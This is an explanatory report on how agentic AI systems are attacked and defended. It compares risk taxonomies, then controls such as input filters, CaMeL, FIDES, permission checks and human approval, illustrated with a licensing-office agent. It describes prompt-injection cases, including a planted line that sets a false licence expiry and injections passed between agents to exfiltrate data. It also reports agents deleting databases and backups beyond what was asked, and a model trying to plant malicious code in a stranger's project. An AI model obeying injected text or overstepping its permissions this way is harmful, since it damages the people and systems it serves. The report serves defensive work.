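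The categories overlap considerably in the agencies' scenarios. The procurement agent illustrates privilege risk, the customer-support agent illustrates design and configuration risk, and the agents that keep replanning illustrate structural risk. But all three scenarios involve a compromised or malicious tool or component connected to the agents, so some of the labels could be swapped without changing the scenarios much. The agencies also put the insider who gets an agent to delete firewall logs under behaviour, although this is a clear case of the confused deputy problem, which they explain under privilege.

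Overlap between the five categories matters less if an organisation uses them as a checklist. Someone planning an agent can ask what might go wrong under each, and it does no harm if the same weakness turns up twice. For detailed threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer organisations to other taxonomies, including MITRE ATLAS and those of the OWASP GenAI Security Project.

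### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify these attacks for NIST, in a voluntary report numbered AI 100-2e2025. They describe each attack along five dimensions:

1. The type of system, which is either predictive (such as an image classifier) or generative (such as a language model).
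2. The stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, broadly training or deployment.
3. The attacker's goal.
4. What the attacker can control or access. For generative systems this may be the training data, the model itself, the queries sent to it, or the resources it reads while working.
5. How much the attacker knows about the system, from everything (white-box) to very little (black-box).

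The index first groups attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy, or enable misuse by getting around the owner's restrictions on what a model may produce. The first three resemble the security objectives in US law, with privacy in place of confidentiality. A fifth heading, supply chain attacks, describes a route into the system, such as planting a corrupted model, that an attacker could use for any of the four goals.

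Each attack type has a code. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can use it against all three. The index for generative AI has 20 entries but only 13 different attack types, since some types appear under more than one goal. This is reasonable, but it means that a code may show how an attack worked without showing what the attacker was after. An office that recorded an incident only as "NISTAML.015" would have to add NISTAML.02, the code for integrity violations, to show that someone had tampered with its records. For predictive systems, however, model poisoning has one code when it damages availability and another when it damages integrity.

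"Integrity" also has a slightly different meaning here. Vassilev and colleagues say that an attacker violates integrity by making the AI system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. An attacker who makes an assistant leave a contract deadline out of its summary has violated integrity in this sense, even if every file in the organisation is intact. For the licensing office, integrity usually means that the register is correct. A successful injection can make the agent falsely tell an officer that a café passed an inspection, but if she checks before entering anything, the register stays correct.

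The taxonomy's section on agents is only two paragraphs long, and in March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as "still in its early stages". A larger limitation is that they deliberately leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw.

### Framework 2.0 and the Singapore addendum

China's classification, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, covers much more than security. TC260, China's main cyber security standards committee, and CNCERT-CC, its computer emergency response centre, released the framework in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, guided the work, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework. They stress that it isn't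 binding, but they expect China to turn it into binding technical standards much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, lists three classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks come from its use, and derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. SESEC describes the third class as new, which fits DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's note on the first version that lists only the first two. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes all three as present from the start. It gives vulnerability to adversarial attacks as an example of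 an inherent risk, and flaws in chips or software as an example of an application risk.

The first two classes therefore sort risks by origin, and the third sorts them by consequence. This scheme suits a document that has to cover employment and weapons as well as hacking, but it is too coarse for an office trying to diagnose one agent, because nearly everything that could go wrong with that agent is either an inherent risk or an application risk. The entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the first version as applying primarily to the private sector, so a city office was probably not the framework's main audience.

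Singapore's approach is more practical. CSA Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) presents an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines, which set out principles for securing AI throughout its life cycle and have a companion guide that adds practical controls. The agency's page, dated 17 June 2026, describes the addendum as released for public consultation. The addendum is aimed at system owners, which in the example means the licensing office and not the company that trained the model. A life-cycle approach focuses on when the owner can act, so the owner does not first have to identify the kind of attacker or fault involved.

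| Document | Main principle of division | Classes | Where a system compromise falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Cause, with accountability as an exception | Privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability | Any of the five, and often several |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacker's aim, then what the attacker controls | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse, plus supply chain attacks | Usually one of the first three, but only if someone attacked the AI system |
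| China's Framework 2.0 | Origin for two classes, consequence for the third | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent or application |
| CSA Singapore | When the system's owner can act | Stages of the life cycle | Every stage at which the owner could have prevented it |

None of the four classifies risks mainly by the component under attack. NIST's list of what an attacker can control comes fairly close, since it separates the training data, the model, and the documents a model reads. The structural category in the six agencies' guidance also covers components, but it focuses on the links between them.

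### One altered licence, four labels

Suppose the office lets its agent change existing entries so that it can process renewals. A trader whose stall licence expires in December 2026 applies for the usual one-year renewal and attaches a plan of the stall. The plan contains a line of tiny text, worded as a correction from the office, that gives the new expiry date as December 2036. The agent follows the planted line and enters 2036. An inspector notices the ten-year licence a month later.

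Under the six agencies' scheme, this is most obviously a behaviour problem, because an outsider manipulated the agent. The other four categories may also apply. The agent's account could enter any expiry date although renewals last one year, which is a privilege problem. If the software checked the agent's right to change entries only when it started up, there was also a configuration problem. If a separate document-reading agent passed on the false date and the licensing agent trusted it, the problem was also structural. If the log recorded the change but not the attachment, there was also an accountability problem. The repairs differ by category, and the office can make most of them itself. The simplest is probably to have the register refuse any renewal longer than a year.

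Under the NIST classification, which is more precise, this is an attack on a deployed generative system that aims to violate its integrity. The attacker knows little about the system but controls a resource that the model reads, and uses indirect prompt injection. The relevant defences are therefore those against injection, such as training models to rank instructions by trust, detecting planted text, and filtering instructions out of documents. Vassilev and colleagues concede that these don't offer full protection. They suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and, for example, divide the work between models with different permissions. These measures depend partly on the model's developer and partly on whoever built the software around it.

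If the office had a public chat window and the trader typed the same line there, the NIST label would change to direct, even though the register would contain the same false date. The label would change because the trader would now be a user of the system.

Under China's framework, the model's tendency to follow planted text looks like an inherent risk, while the software that accepted a ten-year renewal looks like an application risk. The classification matters because, as Sheehan and Singer explain, the framework pairs particular risks with technical countermeasures. Geopolitechs mentions adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, and checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities during deployment. The city office can't do adversarial training, but it could ask for the tool checks. A single altered licence poses negligible derivative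 risk, although traders might stop trusting the register if it happened often.

The life-cycle approach places the incident at several stages where the office could have acted. During planning, the office could have asked whether the agent needed an unrestricted right to edit entries to handle renewals. Before launch, it could have tested the agent with hostile attachments. Once the agent was running, an officer could have reviewed each day's changes, which would have shortened the incident from a month to a day. This is arguably the most useful of the four approaches for an office that mainly wants to know what to do differently next time, but it would not help a researcher count the incidents that involve prompt injection.

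### Overlaps and gaps

An incident with several causes can be hard to label without being hard to repair. The office can look for single changes that would have prevented the harm. If the model had ignored the planted line, it would have entered 2027. If the register had accepted only one-year renewals, it would have rejected the false date whatever the model did. A better log would only have shortened the investigation. The false date required both the model's error and the register's loose rule, so calling either one the real cause is arbitrary. But the office has a reason to repair the register first, because it can change the rule in an afternoon and test that it works.

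Labels are a bigger problem when someone wants to add up incidents. Suppose ten offices suffer the same attack and each must choose one of the six agencies' five categories. Four might report behaviour, four privilege and two accountability, and a ministry reading the totals would see three problems instead of one. If the offices could choose any number of categories, there would be 31 possible combinations (2^5 − 1), and the totals would depend on how thorough each office had been. These totals are of little use unless the offices also record what happened in a common form.

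NIST's taxonomy has the opposite difficulty, because investigators can't use it without knowing that there was an attacker. The licensing office doesn't know this on the first day. The agent could equally have issued the ten-year licence because it misread a smudged date, and the taxonomy doesn't cover that kind of error. It also doesn't cover the deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, where the owners lost live databases without any attack. The six agencies' categories cover these cases fairly well. For example, the loss at DataTalks.Club involved privilege, because the agent was using the owner's cloud credentials, and behaviour, because it chose a command that deleted far more than he had asked for.

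Ordinary attacks on the software around a model also fall largely outside NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that plug-ins bring supply chain risks, but they count an attack as adversarial machine learning only if it exploits the statistical and data-based properties of the AI system. A ClawHub skill that prompted an agent to send away its own keys would count, but the fake "prerequisite" that got Mac users to install Atomic Stealer would not, because it deceived a person and then ran as normal malware. An office would have to look up the second attack in a different catalogue, even though both could come from the same marketplace. The six agencies can file both under third-party components, although they discuss such components in two of their five categories.

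The classifications cover harm to outsiders less well. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test, the main risk was to that project rather than to the institute's own systems. The six agencies' categories can describe what went wrong on the institute's side: the model's behaviour was misaligned, the set-up gave it internet access, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. But they don't include damage to someone else's system, so an organisation using them gets no reminder that it may have people to warn. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on AI, whereas the project's maintainers faced an attack by an AI agent on ordinary software.

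China's framework includes loss of human control over advanced systems among its risks. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, with people keeping the final decision. The framework also covers flaws that spread from an open-source model to everything built on it, which would matter if a hundred city offices ran the same model. The only countermeasure it proposes is to strengthen assessments of how such flaws spread, and Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open-source risk unsatisfying.

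### How bad is it?

A category describes the kind of failure but not how much harm it did. If the planted line had changed the expiry dates of all 3,000 current licences instead of just one, the incident could still have received the same codes under NIST's taxonomy and the same categories under the six agencies' scheme. The office might also have been able to intervene at the same stage.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and they recommend different approvals for moderate-stakes and high-stakes actions. But they give no severity scale for their five risk categories, so a licensing office has to decide for itself whether extending a stall licence is low-risk. NIST defines risk partly by the severity of the outcome, but it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept because that depends too heavily on the use. This is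 defensible for a taxonomy meant to cover both chatbots and self-driving cars, although it leaves a difficult decision to people with little experience of such attacks.

SESEC lists five risk levels in Framework 2.0, from low to extremely serious, which depend on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. An assessor can establish all of these before anything goes wrong, so the licensing agent would have the same level whether it altered one licence or 3,000. The level can help the office decide how carefully to protect the agent, but not which of two incidents to deal with first. For that, staff would need to record both how many entries changed and what people did while relying on them, since one false licence that let an uninspected gas stove operate in a crowded market could easily be worse than a hundred wrong postcodes.

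## Controls that limit what an agent can do

The controls between the applicant's email and the register largely determine whether a planted line changes one licence or 3,000. Seven controls could apply to an action by the licensing agent, in roughly this order: a filter on what the agent reads, a barrier between planning and untrusted content, a permission check at each tool call, isolation, human approval, a log that the agent cannot alter, and a way to undo changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend several overlapping controls, so that no single failure compromises the whole system. This helps most when the controls fail for different reasons. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same email, but a register that rejects ten-year renewals will block one however the email is worded.

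### Filtering what the agent reads

An input filter examines an email before the agent reads it, and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. A simple filter can delete white text on a white background, so that the model receives only text the officer can see. More elaborate filters are small classifier models that developers train on known attacks and harmless text. The six agencies recommend filtering out injections and validating all inputs, but expect these measures to only partly mitigate common risks.

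Attackers can reword an email until it gets past a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

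Nasr and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to get past a specific defence. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set. An automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios, although this compares hundreds of people with a single method.

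These are worst-case results. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking a filter could see its confidence score after each attempt. An applicant to the licensing office would see only the reply. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to install and they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic attacker: software that rewrites an injection over six rounds, with only the success or failure of each version as feedback. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded after rewriting. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists injection better, the figure rose from zero to 4.6%. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. In the licensing office,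 for example, a filter might flag an honest café owner's message, "please ignore my last email and make it four tables", as an injection.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard installed on GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and its details, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a website. In the second case, an injection can look like an ordinary item on the list. The licensing agent's standing instruction to "deal with new applications" is vague in this way. The office could instead tell it to check the number of tables against the width of the pavement, then either approve the application or refer it to an officer.

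### Separating planning from untrusted content

A filter has to recognise an attack, whereas separation limits what untrusted text can do even if nobody recognises it. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

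1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model. It stores the answer as a value that the planning model never reads.
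4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

For the café owner's application, the program might look like this:

```
application = read_application()
tables = ask_quarantined_model("How many tables?", application)
case = open_case_file(account.address)
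if tables <= case.maximum_tables:
    add_entry(case, tables, expiry=one_year_from_today)
    send_reply(account.email, "Approved")
else:
    refer_to_officer(application)
```

An email that asks for other applicants' files can't add a step to this program, because the planning model wrote the program before the email was opened. The tags protect the values inside each step. The office's policy could let the applicant supply the number of tables but not an expiry date. It would then block the planted date of 2036 even if the planning model had mistakenly written a program that copied the date from the attachment.

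An attacker can still influence which of its existing branches the program takes. If the program asked the quarantined model whether an attached plan leaves enough room for pedestrians, a line planted in the plan could make the model answer yes, and the applicant would get an undeserved permit. The damage would be limited to that permit, because neither branch opens anyone else's file.

#### What CaMeL costs

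Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In other tests, CaMeL was very secure but prevented agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing control, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of their five models.

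Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model has to write its program before it reads any data. It therefore needs information about what each tool will return, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. In the licensing office, a letter that combines an application with a complaint and a change of address might not fit the program, so an officer would have to handle it.

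The measured benefit also depends on the model. In a second test, with 949 planted instructions per model, CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test showed no security benefit to offset CaMeL's drawbacks with that model. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the main argument for CaMeL is that it limits attacks nobody has written yet.

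#### When protected agents talk to one another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it included the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

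They prove that this weakness exists whenever agents can freely pass tool results to one another and at least one tool returns untrusted data. Some user request will then let that data change what another agent does. The inspection agent could still mislead the licensing agent in this way even if each ran CaMeL separately.

Multi-CaMeL gives each message two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, adding the second channel reduced task completion by another 3.2 points.

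### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model continue to choose actions as it goes, and uses labels to restrict them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Suppose the café owner and the officer may read the café's file, and a neighbour and the officer may read the neighbour's. The permitted readers of a letter that draws on both files are

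{owner, officer} ∩ {neighbour, officer} = {officer},

so the agent can't send the letter to the café owner.

The software checks two main rules before a tool call. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. A crude version of the first rule would stop the licensing agent almost completely, because reading a single email would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without reading their contents.

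If the planning model needs information from the text, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker who controls *k* yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^*k* combinations. Three questions allow at most eight, few enough to check what the agent would do in each case. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main test because most of its tasks didn't need them.

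That test used AgentDojo and the model GPT-4o. An ordinary agent followed 152 planted instructions. FIDES followed 21 without its rules and none with them. An ordinary agent under the same rules also followed none, so the advantage of FIDES is mainly that it can do more work while staying within the rules. The share of tasks completed without an attack was:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
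|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings, weighted equally, fell from about 84% to 42% with the rules alone and to 50% with FIDES. The loss was smaller with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with which FIDES completed 68% of tasks in the travel setting.

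Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. The licensing agent's work is uncomfortably close to this, since it acts on what applicants write.

The perfect security score also depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. The licensing office would have to decide for itself whether to trust, for example, an inspector's notes that quote a café owner. The labels also don't stop an observer from inferring information from the sequence of the agent's actions.

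### Checking each tool call

A permission check compares a requested action with what the agent is allowed to do at that moment. The six agencies recommend a central service that verifies the agent's identity and authority for every request. Checking every request would prevent the problem with cached permissions.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing such checks as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system should enforce payment limits itself, because it will apply them regardless of what the model has read. The guide also explains why checking an account's rights isn't enough. Suppose an agent that processes invoices pays to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. The check therefore also has to compare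 the payment with the agent's task.

Progent, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, allows only tool calls that fit a policy derived from the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent lowered task completion by at most seven points, a much smaller drop than CaMeL's, but it stops fewer attacks than CaMeL does.

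Checks that rely on a language model's judgement share some of the model's weaknesses. DRIFT, another of the ten defences, uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Rewriting raised attack success against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The six agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and these results suggest using that agent alongside fixed rules rather than in place of them.

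A permission check misses harmful actions that the rules allow. If it judges each call separately, it can also miss harmful combinations, such as reading a private file and then sending an email. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as single ones, and reviewing any tool that gains a new action in an update. The licensing office can limit the damage by setting the register to accept at most 20 new permits a day from the agent. An attacker who finds wording that tricks the agent would then get 20 permits on the first day instead of hundreds.

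### Isolation

Isolation keeps an agent away from files, programs and networks that its job doesn't require. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that an injection with limited impact in a tightly sandboxed agent could cause data theft or unauthorised changes in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. The six agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, so that a failure in one doesn't spread.

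OpenAI warns that a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, doesn't provide isolation by itself, so a purchased agent may not be isolated. The licensing office could run its agent on a machine that can connect only to the model, the mailbox, the case files, the register and the outgoing mail service. If the agent then followed a planted instruction to download a program from a website, the connection would fail.

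The Frontier Model Forum also describes software that stops agents from automatically fetching web addresses that aren't in a public index, which blocks the theft of data through web addresses. But isolation can't block connections that the agent needs. For example, an agent that writes to applicants needs the outgoing mail service, which will send a letter even if it contains someone else's address.

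### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

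An agent that needs all three properties should work under human supervision or another reliable check. The third property also covers changes to records, which Willison's version leaves out.

Meta gives examples of agents that avoid one of the three properties. A research agent can browse the web in a sandbox that holds none of the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to internal systems can be limited to reading material from authors the company trusts. An agent can also change which property it avoids during a session, for example by collecting information from the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The licensing agent needs all three properties, so under this rule a person has to approve its actions.

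Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marked it as "safe" for an agent to combine untrusted input with the power to change things. He argued that this combination can cause harm even without private data, and that adding an exception would make the rule less simple. For example, a city agent might read messages from market traders and update a public page about closures. Even if it had no access to private data, one planted message could make it announce that tomorrow's market is cancelled.

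Because the rule applies within a single session, it also leaves a gap when an agent has memory, so the office would have to count the notes file as both private data and untrustworthy input. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other ordinary protections. The company says that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes, and that a design can comply and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

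### Human approval

Human approval can stop a harmful action that every automatic control has allowed, if the reviewer notices the harm. The six agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider who asked an agent to "clean up" the firewall logs.

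One proposal is to have several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and to add a human approver for high-stakes ones. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams check less, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on approval by agents alone.

#### Do people still read the requests?

The evidence that people approve agents' requests without reading them carefully is weaker than the frequency of warnings suggests. The Frontier Model Forum says that people may click through requests without attention, creating an illusion of oversight, but it gives no measurements. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue and attackers who manipulate the person approving, but they give no figures either. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users more often approve every action automatically, but this doesn't show how carefully people read the requests they still approve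 one by one.

Officers presumably pay less attention to each approval request as the number of requests grows, and an office can reduce that number by requiring approval for fewer actions. If the licensing agent handles 200 applications a month with four tool calls each, approving every call means 800 requests a month, or 40 per working day. Requiring approval only for the register entry would reduce this to ten per working day. The office could also measure its officers' attention by planting a few wrong entries among the requests and counting how many they reject.

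OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. The software should take these details from the tool call itself, since a hijacked model may describe its action misleadingly. An officer has a good chance of noticing the mistake if the request reads "renewal, expires December 2036", but almost none if it reads "update register: allow?"

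Requiring approval for an agent's last step doesn't undo its earlier ones. If an officer refuses to send a letter that contains another trader's criminal-record check, the agent has still read the file, and the text may remain in its memory or leave the system by another route.

### Logs that the agent cannot alter

Logs let someone detect an attack and find out what the agent did, although they can't stop an attack by themselves. The six agencies recommend running agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs. The surrounding software then records each action, and a hijacked agent can't delete the evidence. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with the logs. This could reveal an agent that reports acknowledging an application but omits that it also attached another person's file.

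OpenAI says an organisation should log at least who started the task, which agent performed it, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. It also recommends removing or obscuring sensitive content, since a complete log of the licensing agent's context would be a second copy of the case files.

If nobody reviews an agent's logs while it works, they are useful only after harm has occurred. The six agencies acknowledge that these logs are large and repetitive, which makes it hard to extract meaningful information from them. If the office uses another AI model to review the logs, that model will also read any instructions planted in the recorded emails, so its only tool should be one that raises an alert.

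### Undoing what the agent did

The six agencies use "rollback" partly to mean returning an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. They also want people to be able to reverse an agent's actions after a task. The licensing office needs both, because going back to last week's version of the agent doesn't reinstate the forty licences that this week's version revoked.

The register could keep every old entry and add each change as a new version. Staff could then undo the agent's changes without losing the officers' work from the same day. The agent must not be able to delete old versions or backups. Agents deleted backups at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS.

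The agent has to stop before anyone restores the data. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped task may leave behind a token that another service can still use, and revoking a token doesn't necessarily stop work already in progress. OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy.

Rollback can't undo a disclosure. Nor can it give a stallholder back the day's trade they lost when an inspector sent them home because of a false revocation. The office should therefore require approval before disclosures and other actions with permanent effects. It can rely more on rollback for entries that nobody has used yet.

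### Low-risk work first

The six agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to widen their access and autonomy in stages. Organisations should evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their roles. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

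Read literally, the limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks rules out a lot of useful work, including much of the licensing agent's. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, which strengthens this objection. Renewing an unchanged licence is low-risk, but a web form with fixed rules can do it without exposure to prompt injection. Agents are most useful for letters and documents that fixed rules can't handle, but untrusted text also has the most influence in those tasks.

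Strict limits can also create security risks. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push people towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells agents, but the argument is plausible. An officer with a backlog and no approved agent might paste case files into a chatbot on her own phone.

The advice is easier to defend if an organisation applies it to individual actions instead of whole jobs. Drafting a permit decision for an officer is fairly low-risk, even when granting the permit is not. The requirement that tasks be non-sensitive is harder to meet, although the office has already removed the agent's access to criminal-record checks. The agencies also make recommendations on approving high-stakes actions, which suggests that they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work.

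Widening an agent's autonomy in stages requires evidence, and one month without errors provides only a limited amount. If the agent handles 200 applications in a month without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate it would process 200 without an error about one time in twenty (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 applications without an error, or 15 months of work. Even that record would reveal little about how the agent handles attacks, since there may not have been any. The office also has to test the agent with hostile applications and vary them based on which ones fail.

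The licensing office could proceed like this:

| Stage | What the agent does alone | What officers do | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extracts details from applications and drafts decisions, without access to the register or outgoing mail | Make every entry and send every reply | The drafts are reliable, and hostile test applications affect only the draft |
| 2 | Also sends a fixed message when a document is missing | Approve each permit after seeing the application and the proposed entry | Officers reject the wrong entries that the office plants among the requests |
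| 3 | Also grants permits for up to six café tables for one year, with a limit of 20 a day | Approve everything else and review a random tenth of the agent's permits | The office returns to stage 2 after any unauthorised change |

The third stage leaves some risk. If an attacker obtained 20 false permits in a day, a random review of one in ten permits would have about an 88% chance of including at least one false permit (1 − 0.9^20). If the attacker obtained only one, the review would miss it nine times out of ten. That may be tolerable for a permit to put six tables on a pavement, but not for a stall with a gas stove.

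## How protection levels are set, and what an agent does to them

Under graded protection, an organisation sets a system's protection level by estimating the harm a compromise would cause. That level determines the system's control baseline, the security controls it must have. The office has the same reason, on a smaller scale, to protect stall licences better than permits for café tables.

The estimate leaves out how likely a compromise is. NIST has agencies assess risk in a separate step, by combining a system's category with information about threats and weaknesses. A register that attackers probe every day therefore gets the same level as one they have never noticed, if a false entry would do equal harm in both. This stops an organisation from arguing for a lower level because nothing has happened yet. An agent that makes a system easier to attack doesn't raise its level unless a compromise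 would also do more harm than before.

### How China calculates a level

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, in the version in force since 1 January 2026, requires network operators to follow MLPS (*网络安全法(2025修正)*, text from the internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). Among other things, they must name a person responsible for security, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data.

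The method for calculating a level is in a national standard, GB/T 22240-2020. Its matrix also appears in the National Radio and Television Administration's *广播电视网络安全等级保护定级指南* (2020), a grading guide for broadcasters. An operator has to work out whose interests a compromise would harm, and how badly:

| Whose interests suffer | General damage | Serious damage | Particularly serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
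| Citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

General damage reduces an organisation's capacity but leaves its main functions running, and it causes small losses and limited effects on society. Serious damage significantly reduces the organisation's capacity and seriously affects its main functions. Particularly serious damage may leave the organisation unable to carry out its functions at all.

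A system is never rated above level 2 if its compromise would harm only individuals or companies. If the licensing office leaked every trader's criminal-record check, the traders could suffer particularly serious damage, but the matrix would still give level 2 unless the leak also harmed social order or the public interest. The broadcasting regulator partly addresses this by advising that big-data systems that hold large amounts of personal information and serve the public should in principle be at least level 3.

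An operator applies the matrix twice, once to the system's information and once to its service, and takes the higher result. The information grade covers disclosure as well as tampering, and the service grade covers outages. For the licensing office, the calculation might look like this:

| | Information | Service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence register | A false entry lets an uninspected gas stove operate in a crowded market, which is serious damage to the public interest (level 3) | Inspectors have to phone the office for a morning, which is general damage to the public interest (level 2) | Level 3 |
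| Enquiry mailbox | Strangers read people's questions, which is general damage to individuals (level 1) | People find it harder to reach a public service, which is general damage to the public interest (level 2) | Level 2 |

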